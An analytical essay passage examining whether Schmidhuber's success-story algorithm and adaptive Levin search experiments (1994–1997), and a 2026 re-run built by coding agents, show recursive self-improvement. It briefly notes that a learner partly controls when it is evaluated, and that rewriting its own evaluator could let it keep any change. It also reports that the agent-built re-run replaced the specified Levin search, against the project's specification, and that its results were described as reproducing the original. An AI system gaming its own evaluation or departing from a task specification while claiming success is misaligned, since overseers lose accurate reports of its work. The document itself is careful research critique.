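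In a simple case, repeated testing makes a useless change much less likely to survive. Suppose each step brings a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the learner does, and a change with no effect has to beat an average of exactly 0.5. If SSA tests the change just once, after 101 steps, the change will pass half the time. Waiting for 1,001 steps doesn't alter that probability, because SSA doesn't require the average to be higher by any particular margin. But if SSA tests the change after every one of the first 100 steps, the probability that it passes every time is only about 4 per cent.

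Repeated testing is a good defence against flukes when conditions are stable. It doesn't help when reward follows a rising trend, as in the kt² example, where a useless change passes every test.

The learner also partly controls when the tests take place. In the 1994 system, SSA checks the policy after every instruction except while a self-modification program is running, and such a program ends only when it executes a special end instruction. Without this exception, SSA would almost always undo a change whose benefits took time to appear, because the average since the change would start at zero. The exception also protects pairs of changes that are harmful separately but useful together. In the 1997 version, the end instruction includes a number that helps determine how many more rewards must arrive before the next call to SSA.

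This gives a learner considerable power over its own evaluation, but that power has limits. Time spent waiting lowers the average reward like any other time without reward. Because every instruction keeps a minimum probability, the expected delay in the 1994 system is finite.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, made the bolder claim that the method "automatically learns to extend self-evaluations until the collected reward statistics are reliable". The theorem does not show this, because it holds whatever the timing of the calls, even for a learner that always calls SSA too soon. In a stable environment, a longer wait makes a clearly harmful change less likely to pass, but it need not make a useless change less likely to pass a single test, as the coin-toss case shows. In one of the 1997 experiments, on learning a series of functions, the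 designers themselves set the interval at five rewards.

These replies reasonably defend the learner, which has to act on the data it has and cannot rerun its history. Researchers, however, can restart the program from the same point, leave out a change, and see whether reward still rises. So although doubt about causes limits what follows from the theorem, experiments could have reduced that doubt.

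### Does a fixed undo rule disqualify the system?

The learner can rewrite its policy but not SSA. In a heading of his 1994 report, Schmidhuber calls this undo procedure the "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy". The learner can influence when SSA runs, but it cannot alter the comparison SSA makes, and it can change the stack of old policies only by adding to it through new self-modifications.

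Schmidhuber could be accused of inconsistency here, because in the same report he criticizes earlier self-improving programs partly for leaving many essential aspects of their behaviour unmodifiable. He also doesn't call a system "self-referential" if one fixed learning algorithm adjusts another, because he thinks the extra level usually just postpones the problem of assigning credit.

In those systems, however, a fixed algorithm produces the changes, whereas SSA only selects which changes to keep. In the 1994 system, the policy itself generates the changes, and it can alter the probabilities that determine what it tries next. Kirsch and Schmidhuber faced a similar question about their own method, in which neural networks modify themselves and a fixed rule gives more running time to those that perform better. They left open whether such a rule should count as a "(minimalistic) meta optimizer",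 observing that optimisers usually specify how a solution should change.

Current researchers disagree about how much of a system can stay fixed if it is to count as recursively self-improving. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes a system as a precursor, not a complete instance, if its rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes remain largely fixed. The 1994 system falls between the two because its way of proposing changes can vary, but its rules for selecting and evaluating them are fixed.

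The same survey discusses hyperagents under the heading of improving the improvement process. These programs, built around a language model, can edit both the part that solves tasks and the part that makes the edits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Hyperagents* that a fully self-referential algorithm should in principle be able to change its selection and evaluation mechanisms too. But they kept both fixed in their main experiments, explaining that a fixed selection rule helped them isolate the effects of self-modification. If fixed evaluation is enough to exclude the 1994 system, it also excludes these experiments.

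Other definitions, such as the one in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), require a fixed evaluator. That paper defines recursive improvement over a chain of successors "under one fixed outer system". Each successor must achieve either a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed or a greater one with the same resources. The producer must also have causally helped to create the successor. SSA supplies the fixed evaluator, but it does not guarantee the saving in work or the causal help.

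*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is *structural* if a revision that the system inherits controls a later round of improvement, and *effective* if it leads to better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. The design of the 1994 system allows structural recursion, since a surviving change can alter how the policy generates the next one. This does not require SSA itself to be modifiable. The paper also treats the reliability of selection as a separate matter that needs its own error guarantee. SSA has no such guarantee, because it puts no limit on how often a useless change will survive.

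The fixed undo rule is therefore a poor reason to deny that the system could improve itself recursively. It does rule the system out under definitions that require the evaluator itself to change, such as the open-ended kind described by Chen, Wang and Qu. But if the learner could rewrite the rule's comparison, it could keep any change by lowering the standard, and a growing stack of surviving changes would be even weaker evidence of improvement.

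SSA's fixed rule is a bigger problem when we try to explain why a learner improved. A plant breeder can improve a crop for many generations by keeping the best seeds, even though the mutations remain just as random. In the same way, SSA could raise a learner's reward by filtering changes from a source that never gets better at proposing them. Testing whether the self-modifying policy contributed more than such a source would require comparing it with a fixed modifier, with SSA filtering the changes in both runs.

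## Evidence from experiments on learners that changed their own policies

The 1994 report contains the earliest experiments with a self-modifying policy under this undo rule. Schmidhuber and his colleagues at IDSIA added harder tasks between 1996 and 1998. Performance improved greatly in nearly all of the experiments. It is harder to establish whether the learners also became better at learning, because that depends on what the researchers compared them with.

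### How incremental self-improvement runs

The learner's memory consists of numbered cells. Work cells hold numbers, including inputs from the environment. Program cells hold the program, which is not fixed. Each program cell has a table that gives the probability of every value the cell might take, and these tables are the policy. Initially, all the values in a table are equally likely.

A pointer starts at the first program cell. The learner draws an instruction from that cell's table, draws the instruction's arguments from the tables of the cells that follow, and executes the result. The pointer then moves to the next unused cell, unless the instruction was a jump. If the draw breaks a rule, for example by referring to a nonexistent cell, the pointer returns to the start. The learner therefore composes its program anew on each pass, while running it.

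In the 1994 version, 13 of the 17 general instructions do ordinary things such as adding, copying, comparing and jumping. The other four concern the policy:

- *IncP* raises the probability of one value in one program cell.
- *DecP* lowers it.
- *GetP* copies a current probability into a work cell, where other instructions can use it.
- *EndSelfMod* ends a self-modification program, after which the success-story algorithm (SSA) resumes its checks.

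IncP takes a number c between 1 and 99 and changes the probability P of the chosen value to

1 − (c/100) · (1 − P).

IncP raises the probability of one value in a cell and multiplies the probabilities of all the other values by c/100, so the total remains 1. Each of the 19 possible values starts at about 0.053. A single IncP with c = 50 raises one of them to 0.526 and halves the rest to 0.026. IncP and DecP have no effect if they would push any probability below the minimum, here 0.001.

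A self-modification program begins with the first IncP or DecP after the learner starts running, or after the previous EndSelfMod. It can include ordinary instructions, so the learner can in principle calculate which probability to change next. At first, though, changes happen by chance, when the pointer lands on an IncP whose randomly drawn arguments are valid.

The design allows recursion because the learner draws IncP and its arguments from the same tables that IncP changes. Suppose one change makes the learner more likely to choose IncP in cell 20, and another makes the arguments there more likely to select a cell near the start of the program. From then on, the learner changes itself more often, and its changes more often affect the instructions it executes most. Both are second-order changes, and the system needs no separate module to make them.

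### Writing numbers and crossing a maze

The first task in the 1994 report was to set each of 30 variables to its own index, from 0 in variable 0 to 29 in variable 29. Every 1,000 time steps, the learner received a reward equal to the number of correct variables, and the environment reset all 30 to zero. Only one of the 19 instructions, Write, could alter a variable, and the initial policy did not favour it over the other 18. Write helped only if its two arguments referred to the same number.

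Schmidhuber ran two versions of the learner for a billion time steps each, long enough for a million rewards. In one version IncP and DecP had no effect, so every probability stayed at its starting value. This version collected a total of 1.41 million, an average of 1.41 per reward. About 1.0 of that average came from variable 0, which is correct after every reset without any action by the learner.

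The version that could change its policy collected 18.7 million, out of a possible 30 million. Leaving out the free point, it earned over 40 times as much as the other version. Its average reward rose quickly and then more slowly:

| Share of life completed | Average reward (maximum 30) |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10.5 |
| 30 per cent | 18.2 |
| 50 per cent | 20.7 |
| 100 per cent | 23.7 |

We would expect the flattening from ordinary learning on a task with a maximum score. It also doesn't count against recursion, because even a learner that keeps getting better at learning eventually has few errors left to correct.

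The second task came from a 1991 paper by Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher. An agent must cross a 9-by-6 grid in which seven fields contain obstacles. Each time it reaches the goal, it receives a reward of 100 and goes back to the start. Sutton's learner received the agent's exact position. Schmidhuber's learner received only signals showing whether each neighbouring field was blocked and a few values such as the position of its own pointer, so different places in the grid could look the same to it.

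With IncP and DecP switched on, the average trip had fallen to 79.7 time steps by the end of the run, compared with 12,637 when they were off. The shortest trip took 22 time steps, compared with 168 without them. The best possible route has 14 moves, so the learner's average trip was still far from optimal, although the time steps also include its bookkeeping.

Schmidhuber gives the total reward without self-modification as 79 million, which is inconsistent with the other figures in the report. At 12,637 steps per trip, a billion steps allow about 79,000 trips, which are worth 7.9 million. The printed exponent is probably wrong. The total with self-modification was 957 million, so the true ratio is about 120 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

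In another run on the same maze, Schmidhuber made the inputs unreliable. Progress was much slower at first. After 383 million steps, the shortest trip had taken 51 steps, and over the next 533 million the record improved only to 50. Then the learner broke its record 13 times within about 100 million steps, reaching 20. The record was 18 when the run ended at 1.5 billion steps.

That is better than the 22 steps it took with good inputs, though this run was longer. The start, the goal and the obstacles never moved, so a fixed sequence of moves was enough to solve the maze. The learner may have made little use of its inputs in either run.

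The run with good inputs had a similar burst of improvement. After 2.75 million steps the record was 83, and it stayed there for another 5.28 million. It then fell to 32 in six drops over about 2.5 million steps. Schmidhuber thought the learner had apparently made a "revolutionary" discovery, which allowed a series of smaller improvements.

A learner that had found a better way of changing itself might well produce such a burst, but so might one that had only found a better way of crossing the maze. For example, once a program contains a loop that moves the agent in roughly the right direction, many small adjustments that were useless before become worthwhile. Records are also a noisy measure, because each is the best trip out of thousands or millions. As the average trip gets shorter, the learner makes more trips in the same time and has more chances of a lucky one.

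Schmidhuber wrote that these experiments were "not designed to impress but to illustrate" how the system works, and that he had not attempted a statistically significant evaluation or a comparison with other learning systems. He reports one life for each version. Having only one life is a minor weakness for the basic finding that the learner earned more because it could change its policy, since the differences are large and each average covers many rewards. It matters more for the bursts, whose timing could vary widely from one life to another.

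### Functions, keys and pursuit

For the 1997 article, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a smaller version of the system with seven instructions, 50 program cells and seven work cells. Its only instruction for changing the policy, IncProb, raises a probability by 15 per cent and then rescales all the values in that cell. One call raises a probability from its starting value of 0.143 to about 0.161, a much smaller change than IncP could make.

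The learner had to compute five functions of increasing difficulty: x + y, x + y − z, and the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. Each trial began with random values of x, y and z in three work cells. The learner earned a reward of 1 if the number in another cell came within 0.0001 of the correct answer. The harder functions gradually replaced the easier ones as its reward increased.

After about 100 million trials, the learner could compute the eighth power almost perfectly. Its most probable program had six steps:

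1. Subtract y from z.
2. Subtract the result from x, which gives x + y − z.
3. Multiply the result by itself, which gives the second power.
4. Multiply the new result by itself, which gives the fourth power.
5. Do so once more, which gives the eighth power.
6. Jump back to the start.

Each calculating instruction fills four program cells, one for the instruction and three for its arguments, so the first five steps depend on 20 cells. At the start, the learner had a 1 in 7²⁰ chance of drawing all 20 values correctly, or about 1 in 80 million billion. By the end, the chance was about 73 per cent, calculated by multiplying the final probabilities in the article. The increase came entirely from changes that the learner generated itself.

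The article describes the life of one such learner. One graph in it is labelled "typical", which suggests there were other runs, but Schmidhuber and colleagues don't say how many there were or how much they varied.

*Simple principles of metalearning* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1996) reports an average for a more elaborate experiment. Two agents of the same design move through a 600 by 500 pixel world with obstacles. Agent A has to find a key and open a door for agent B. Agent B must then go through the door, find a second key and open a second door, which clears the way to the goal. Each agent can sense obstacles, its own key, its own door and the goal, but only within 50 pixels straight ahead. Neither agent receives a reward until one of them touches the goal. That agent then gets 5 and its partner gets 3.

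At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles, largely by chance. Within 130,000 trials, or a billion cycles, the average trial across four simulations had become 60 times shorter, which implies a length of about 5,000 cycles. Several variants of Q-learning failed to solve the task.

This is the most impressive of the results, because the reward comes only after a long chain of actions by two learners that keep changing the conditions for each other. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, also emphasised that their learners solved a complex, partially observable task "solely by self-modifications". The changes did come from the learners themselves, but this does not show whether the learners got better at making them. Schmidhuber's 2017 slides on recursively self-improving AI include both works in their references.

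*Incremental Self-Improvement for Life-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1996) describes a third setting, in which three agents chase one another. Each is both predator and prey, and receives 1 for catching its prey and −1 for being caught. Each agent's task becomes harder as the others improve. According to the summary in the 1997 article, all three discovered better and better strategies for pursuit and evasion, and each built up a history of changes that made its long-term reward less and less negative.

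This is difficult to interpret as a gain in skill. Every point one agent wins is lost by another, so the three rewards always sum to zero, and the agents cannot all have raised their averages over the same period. Each can still satisfy the success-story criterion, because each measures its reward from its own set of tags. A match between late agents and copies of early ones would test their skill directly, but the summary includes no such match and no scores. Two years later, *Using the Success-Story Algorithm for Training Animats with Self-Modifying Policies* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1998) applied the same method to animats, which are artificial animals.

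### What the comparisons isolate

A comparison can support the claim that a learner improved how it learns only if the two sides differ in how they learn and little else, and none of these comparisons comes close to meeting that condition.

| Experiment | Runs reported | Compared with | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 30 variables | One per version | The same system with policy changes off | All learning |
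| Maze | One per version | The same system with policy changes off | All learning |
| Maze, unreliable inputs | One | Its own earlier performance | Experience |
| Five functions | One described | A calculated cost for random search | All learning, and the use of easier tasks |
| Keys and doors | Mean of four | Its own earlier performance, and Q-learning variants | Experience; nearly the whole method of learning |
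| Pursuit | Not stated | Each agent's own earlier reward | Experience, and the opponents' behaviour |

The 1994 runs have the cleanest design because the two versions share the same instructions, environment and measure of time. They also address a serious weakness of the success-story criterion, which can be satisfied when reward rises for reasons unrelated to the learner. In the writing task, average reward showed no significant trend when policy changes were off. The environment was therefore not raising reward by itself, so the learner's changes must have caused the increase. This is good evidence for rung 2 of the ladder.

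But IncP and DecP were the learner's only means of changing its probabilities, so switching them off removed all learning, recursive or not, and left a system that acted at random for its whole life. Beating that system shows that the learner learned, but not that it became any faster at learning. A learner that made only random changes, with SSA discarding the ones that didn't lead to more reward, might also have beaten the switched-off version by a wide margin.

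The speed-up of about a billion reported in the 1997 article is even less informative about recursion. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find a program for the eighth power, while their learner needed about 10⁸. The estimate for random search matches the 7²⁰ possible ways to fill the 20 cells, so it applies to guessing the whole program at once, without learning anything from the easier functions.

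A searcher that never improves its method can succeed in far fewer attempts than the learner's 100 million trials if it keeps what has already worked. Suppose it fills eight cells at random until they compute x + y − z. Finding the two subtractions that the learner ended up with takes about 7⁸ attempts on average, or 5.8 million. Each further power needs one more multiplication, which takes about 7⁴ attempts to find, or 2,401. The whole sequence then takes fewer than 6 million attempts.

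This searcher is idealised because it is told where to put each instruction and when to keep it. The 1997 learner had to determine both through its own changes, which is a real achievement. But the calculation shows that reusing earlier solutions can account for a billionfold speed-up without any improvement in the search method.

The Q-learning comparison in the keys-and-doors world has a different problem, because any of several differences might explain why the self-modifying agents succeeded where Q-learning failed. The agents' inputs were incomplete, which puts standard Q-learning at a disadvantage. The self-modifying agents could use the position of their instruction pointer as memory, so they could act differently in situations that looked identical. They also had SSA. The result shows that the complete system could handle a task that defeated a standard method, but it does not show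 whether second-order changes contributed.

### The missing control

A control with fixed modifiers would have distinguished improvement in the learning process from ordinary learning. Freezing the probabilities of IncP and DecP, the instructions that modify the policy, while letting the others vary doesn't work well, because the probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. If the learner makes Write more likely in a cell, IncP becomes less likely there, so even a change to its ordinary behaviour affects how it will make later changes.

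In a cleaner experiment, an outside source with fixed settings would choose at random when to change a probability, which one to change and by how much. The learner's IncP and DecP instructions would do nothing. Everything else would stay the same, including the other instructions, how time counts against the learner, and the success-story algorithm (SSA). The learner could still improve, but its improvements could not affect the source of later changes.

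In the writing task, the average was 1.4 without learning and 23.7 at the end of the self-modifying learner's life. A control that could not change its own method of change could have shown how much that ability contributed. If the control had also reached about 23, the ability would have contributed almost nothing, whereas if it had stopped at 8, the ability would have mattered a great deal. A fair comparison would need several runs of each version, since chance discoveries can affect a single life for hundreds of millions of steps.

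A second control could have the outside source make changes at the same rate as the self-modifying learner. The learner might have benefited only from finding out how often to change, which is a modest form of learning to learn. If it still did better under this control, it must also have learned something about where to make changes or which ones to make. Even then, only a swap test would show whether the late method was better than the early one.

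Neither the 1994 report nor the 1997 article includes a fixed-modifier control. The article mentions that the 1996 report, *Simple principles of metalearning*, contains experiments in which a variant of Q-learning made the changes and SSA filtered them. Q-learning is a fixed modifier in a broad sense, since its rule doesn't change. But it also represents behaviour differently from a self-modifying policy, so a difference in performance between the two could have several causes. The article gives no results for such a comparison.

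Schmidhuber (1999), in *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning*, also applied one undo rule to two systems. In the abstract, the self-modifying system with its assembler-like instructions illustrates meta-learning, and a neural network in which he treated every connection as a separate agent illustrates multi-agent learning. The abstract does not compare the two systems on a common task.

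Schmidhuber's own reasoning in the 1994 report gave grounds for a control experiment using a learner with a fixed method on the same tasks. He conceded that a system that searches for learning strategies as well as solutions generally has a larger space to search, and that on many toy tasks a conventional algorithm with enough built-in knowledge of the problem would be faster. He expected that the ability to adapt the search might outweigh this disadvantage in the long run. His experiments lasted a billion steps or more, but without the control they couldn't show whether it had.

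He had tried a fixed method first. In September 1994, two months before the first version of the report, he experimented with a search through short programs that slightly raised the probabilities of instructions used in successful ones. He wrote that at first glance it gave "more impressive results than those in the current paper", but warned that this comparison didn't account for how little prior knowledge the newer system had. He was dissatisfied that the method had no principled way of adjusting the probabilities, which led him to incremental self-improvement. The two systems searched in different ways, so their results aren't a controlled comparison. The 1997 article reused the fixed method as adaptive Levin search, with SSA added to undo its mistakes.

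## Evidence from experiments in which the learning rule stayed fixed

Adaptive Levin search produced the best-controlled results of 1997. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran it on the same tasks with and without the success-story algorithm (SSA), so the comparison shows what effect undoing changes had. The system cannot alter how it searches for programs or the rule by which it learns from them.

### Levin search and its adaptive version

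The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the underlying search method in 1973. It looks for a program that solves a given problem, and gives more running time to more probable programs. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions. The search runs in phases:

1. Set a number B to 1.
2. Take every program whose probability p is at least 1/B, and run it for at most pB/c steps, where c is a small constant.
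3. Stop if one of them solves the problem. Otherwise double B and return to step 2.

A program that loops forever wastes only its own time allowance. If the solution has probability p and needs t steps, the whole search takes on the order of t/p steps. For a broad class of problems, no other method is faster by more than a constant factor, though that constant may be large. This guarantee requires a universal programming language, and the instructions in the maze experiments did not form one.

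Plain Levin search starts afresh on every problem. Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, introduced a version that learns from its successes. (POMDPs are tasks in which the learner sees only part of its situation, and EIRA was an earlier name for SSA.) Adaptive Levin search (ALS) keeps a separate table of probabilities for each position in a program. When a program succeeds, ALS raises the probability of the instruction at each position by

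P := P + γ(1 − P),

and multiplies the probabilities of all the other instructions at that position by 1 − γ. The learning rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose.

If nine instructions start out equally likely and γ is 0.32, one success raises the probability of the instruction used at each position from 0.111 to 0.396 and lowers the others to 0.076. If we ignore the instructions' parameters, a successful program of four instructions becomes about 160 times likelier, so a second search for it should take about 1/160 of the time. A program that differs from it in one position becomes 31 times likelier. One that differs in all four falls to about a fifth of its former probability and takes about five times as long to find. Whether ALS speeds up or slows down the next search therefore depends on how similar the next solution is to the last.

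### A large maze, without learning

The larger of the two 1997 mazes measures 39 by 38 and has 952 free fields. The agent can check whether the way ahead is blocked and whether the field to its left or right is free, but it can't tell where it is. If it hits a wall, the program stops and the next one begins from the start.

Plain Levin search took 97,395,311 steps to find a shortest route, which is 127 steps long. The program that produces this route has only four instructions, which amount to doing the following six times: go forward to the fifth opening on the left, then turn left. The chance of drawing this program at random was about 1 in 3.8 million.

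Schmidhuber and colleagues also tried Q-learning on this maze. One variant received as input only the four neighbouring fields, and another only its own last five instructions. Neither solved the maze within a billion steps in five simulations, and random search failed too. A variant that was always given its exact position needed 694,933 steps on average, while Levin search needed about 140 times as many.

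Levin search did well on a large maze with a short solution when the agent couldn't see where it was. The comparison was uneven, because only Levin search could use the jump instruction that made the solution so short. The instruction probabilities stayed equal throughout the run, so Levin search learned nothing and the result has no bearing on self-improvement.

### Seven goals in four sets

The experiment that introduced learning used a 23 by 23 maze with seven goals, numbered by their distance from the start. The agent worked through four sets of goals. The first set contained goals 1 to 4, and each later set added one more. The agent spent ten epochs on each set, and in every epoch it had to find all the goals in the set in order. ALS updated its probabilities after each goal.

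In some runs, the researchers reset the probabilities to equal values whenever the set changed, so that experience could carry over only within a set. In others they never reset them. The totals below are in thousands of steps:

| Method | Best γ | First epoch of each set | Other 36 epochs | All 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS, with resets | 0.32 | 1,600 | 70 | 1,670 |
| ALS and SSA, with resets | 0.45 | 984 | 66 | 1,050 |
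| ALS, without resets | 0.05 | 980 | 840 | 1,820 |
| ALS and SSA, without resets | 0.20 | 671 | 202 | 873 |

Plain Levin search took 39.4 million steps. This matches the sum of its first epochs on the four sets, so the fair comparison is with the first-epoch column. In that column, ALS alone, with resets, needed 25 times fewer steps, and ALS with SSA, without resets, needed 59 times fewer. Plain Levin search doesn't learn, so all 40 epochs would have taken it about 394 million steps.

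These results are good evidence of transfer from one task to another. Plain Levin search took 17.3 million steps to find goal 7 alone. ALS with SSA found all seven goals in 405,000 steps in its first epoch on the last set, even though a reset had just erased everything it had learned from the earlier sets. Within that epoch, solving the easier goals saved more steps than it took.

SSA reduced the total by 37 per cent with resets and by 52 per cent without them. It also made it worthwhile to carry experience from one set to the next without resets, which lowered the total with SSA but raised it for ALS alone.

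The learning rates help explain this. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 values of γ, from 0.01 to 0.95, and tuned each method separately. Without resets or SSA, only low rates worked, because a high rate tied the search too closely to old solutions. But at a rate of 0.05, ALS was probably slow to learn even the goals it met in every epoch. SSA made a higher rate safe. In the runs without resets, about two-thirds of the steps SSA saved came from the 36 epochs in which every goal was familiar.

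Tuning the learning rate separately for each method makes the comparison fairer, since ALS alone did not lose because of a badly chosen rate. At other rates the gap was often wider. With SSA, the system solved every task within 100 million steps at all 95 rates, whereas ALS alone, without resets, failed on many goals at high rates. Still, the totals use each method's best rate, on the same tasks used to choose it. The SSA runs also included a little random noise, which improved their results slightly and would have worsened those of ALS alone. The article does not report how much the totals varied from run to run.

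Transfer also had a drawback, as ten epochs of practice on goals 1 to 4 made goal 5 harder to find. Even with SSA, the first epoch of the second set took 345,000 steps without a reset and 237,000 with one. In the final epochs, when the learner had settled on its routes, runs with a reset again took fewer steps. Schmidhuber and colleagues attributed the difference to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions.

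### How undoing a change helped with goal 6

Goals 5 and 6 show how a success can get in the way of the next one. The shortest program for goal 5 was:

1. Go forward until blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump back to instruction 1, eleven times.
3. Go forward until blocked, then turn right.
4. Go forward until blocked, then turn right.

The shortest program for goal 6 starts with the same three instructions as the program ALS found for goal 5, but its fourth instruction jumps back to instruction 3 three times. After finding goal 5, ALS made another right turn more likely in the fourth position and a jump less likely. A slightly more complex program for goal 5 also ends in a jump, and ALS would have had less to change for goal 6 if it had learned from that program.

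During the long search for goal 6, the learner earned too little new reward to maintain its average since the recent changes, so SSA undid changes until its criterion held again. This made the jump more likely, and the learner found goal 6 sooner. In the runs without resets, SSA cut the first epoch of the third set from 192,000 steps to 85,000.

SSA removed many changes in this way. After the last epoch, ALS alone had 377 changes in force with resets and 996 without them, while ALS with SSA had 61 and 63. Schmidhuber and colleagues concluded that SSA kept about 16 per cent of all changes with resets and 6 per cent without them. These percentages compare separate runs with different learning rates, but the differences are large enough to leave little doubt that SSA discarded most of the changes ALS made.

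The maze experiment also partly answers the worry that SSA can't tell useful changes from lucky ones. Here the researchers could compare runs with and without the undo rule, and using the rule saved time overall. They didn't test individual changes by leaving them out one at a time, so we still don't know how many of the 61 or 63 surviving changes were useful.

### What the system could not improve

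An early update in ALS can make a later one happen sooner, because the probabilities determine how soon the search finds the next solution, and each solution triggers another update. This might count as one modification making later modifications better on a loose reading of rung 3 of the ladder, but that reading would make all successful transfer from one task to the next count as recursive self-improvement.

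The swap test proposed by Chen, Zhu and Zheng gives a clearer answer. If ALS from the first epoch and ALS from the last were given the same table of probabilities and the same task, they would behave identically, because only their tables differed. The procedure that produces improvements has therefore not improved. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* similarly treats repeated updates under a fixed rule as ordinary learning.

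The learning rule improved in one respect, but only because the researchers found values of γ that worked far better than others. The reported totals exclude this tuning. Even if all 95 rates had done as well as the best, tuning ALS with SSA without resets would have taken 83 million steps. A learner that tuned its own rule would have had to run such trials within its single lifetime.

Schmidhuber later criticized this kind of rule in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describing earlier attempts to make universal search learn from experience as heuristic, suboptimal and "prone to overfitting". The description fits ALS, and its trouble with goal 6 is an example.

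The 1997 article presents ALS and incremental self-improvement as two implementations, with separate experiments, that share only the undo rule. The two are easy to confuse because both names appear in the title. cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a web page about a recent re-run of the maze experiment, conflates them by describing incremental self-improvement as a variant that "pairs SSA with adaptive Levin search". A reader of that description could mistakenly attribute the fall from 39.4 million steps to under a million to a system that rewrote its own way of learning.

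### The 2026 re-run

Agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, built this re-run and 57 others in about 41 hours in May 2026. According to cybertronai's *Session Report* (2026), the person in charge told the agents early on to continue without him until they finished. cybertronai's *RESULTS* lists the maze experiment as reproducing the original, which can mean either a qualitative or a quantitative match.

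The re-run was very different from the 1997 experiment. The learner started in the centre of a 5-by-5 maze and had to reach each of the four corners in turn, with 200 attempts at each. The corners were equally far away, so the tasks didn't get harder. Instead of Levin search, the learner used REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when good results follow them. The project's specification required agents to keep the original search when re-implementing work on Levin search, but the re-run replaced it. The re-run also used one default learning rate for every version, whereas the 1997 experiment tuned each method separately.

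cybertronai compared SSA with the same learner without SSA and with a learner that started from scratch at each corner. These are the shares of late attempts that reached the goal, averaged over ten runs:

| Corner | With SSA | Without SSA | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
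| Mean | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Undoing changes helped on average, as it did in 1997. However, the example that cybertronai emphasises is misleading. In that single run, the learner with SSA reached the third corner in about eight steps and the learner without SSA never reached it. Over all ten runs, the learner with SSA did slightly worse at that corner.

The re-run did not reproduce the benefit of transfer. In 1997, experience with earlier goals saved millions of steps, but in the re-run the learner that forgot everything did best. cybertronai attributes this to the small maze, where each corner is easy to learn from scratch, and expects a harder maze to favour SSA. This explanation is plausible, but the project has not tested a harder maze.

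cybertronai also had to weaken the undo rule. Reward fell whenever the goal moved, and SSA responded by undoing nearly everything the learner had kept, so the re-run protects each change from testing for its first 200 steps. cybertronai suggests that the 1997 experiment avoided this problem by running each task for millions of steps. But with SSA, all 40 epochs together took only about a million steps. A likelier reason is that each new set in 1997 included all the old goals, so the learner went on earning reward from what it already knew while it searched for the new one.

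## Evidence from the run records: whether self-changes improved later self-changes

The experiments of 1994 and 1997 had no control with a fixed modifier, so we can't tell from their total rewards whether the learners became better at modifying themselves. Schmidhuber and his co-workers also reported how often the learners changed themselves, how many changes survived, and what a few of the surviving changes altered. These details are the most direct evidence available on rungs 3 and 4 of the ladder.

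### Changes to the instructions that make changes

Schmidhuber counted 167 surviving changes at one point in the run of the learner that wrote numbers into 30 variables. Five of them altered the probability of IncP, the instruction that raises probabilities, in program cell 14. Eight altered the probability of EndSelfMod, which ends a self-modification program, in various cells. He dates the count to step 80 million, probably a misprint for 800 million, because the learner had 143 surviving changes at step 500 million and 185 at the end of the run, at step one billion. Linear interpolation between those figures gives 168 at step 800 million.

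Schmidhuber suggested several interpretations of these entries, including "learning to create directed mutations" and "learning how to learn". The counts establish that second-order changes occurred and that some survived the success-story algorithm (SSA), which could not be established from the design alone.

These changes are not especially numerous, however. Each program cell had 19 possible values, so if the 167 changes had fallen evenly across the values, about nine would have affected IncP and another nine EndSelfMod. This baseline is crude because the learner picked the value to change by reading a memory cell, and the numbers in memory were not evenly spread. Schmidhuber also gives the five changes in cell 14 only as an example, so there may have been more changes to IncP elsewhere. Five changes in one of about 90 cells is a striking cluster, but he notes that surviving changes of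 all kinds tended to cluster in a few cells. The counts give no evidence that SSA favoured changes to the modifying instructions over other changes.

We also don't know whether these changes helped, because the report doesn't state whether they made IncP more or less likely. A second-order change can survive without being useful if it accompanies a useful first-order change. One way this could happen is for a single self-modification program to make both, since SSA evaluates a program's changes together. But that can't have been the usual way, because 132 programs made the 185 changes present at the end of the run, so at least 79 of them made only one change each.

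The success-story criterion allows a useless change to survive because later programs succeeded. Schmidhuber observed that the success-story algorithm (SSA) hardly ever undid changes older than those of the ten most recent surviving programs. Later learning may have depended on these older changes, or later successes may have kept them in place whether or not they helped. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes the general problem that when a system chooses its own modifications on limited evidence, it adds a layer of selection that can itself overfit.

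### How often the learners changed themselves

In the variable-writing task, the learner made 36,729 changes in its first million steps and 9,045 in its second. By step 10 million the rate had fallen to about 4,000 per million steps, but by step 400 million it had risen to 6,600. In the 1997 function-learning task, self-modifications became much more frequent soon after the start and much rarer near the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues took this to mean that the learner had first found self-modification useful and later learned that there was little left to learn.

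The researchers wrote that it was "quite difficult" to find out to what extent the learner used self-modifying instructions to learn how to use self-modifying instructions, and that their graph gave only a "vague idea" of this. They compared the pattern to Hans-Paul Schwefel's 1974 work on evolutionary search that adjusts its own mutation rate. They considered their learner new in that it also concentrated its changes on promising parts of the policy.

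Both patterns have simpler explanations than learning to adjust the rate of change, which would be a modest kind of second-order learning. Each self-modification in the 1994 system takes up to six time steps: four to draw IncP and its three arguments, one to save the old table, and one to restore it if SSA undoes the change. SSA undid nearly all of the early changes, so the changes made in the first million steps used about 220,000 steps, while those made in the second million used about 54,000. A learner that had merely stopped wasting a sixth of its time would show the same decline, and it would receive more reward without having become any better at choosing changes.

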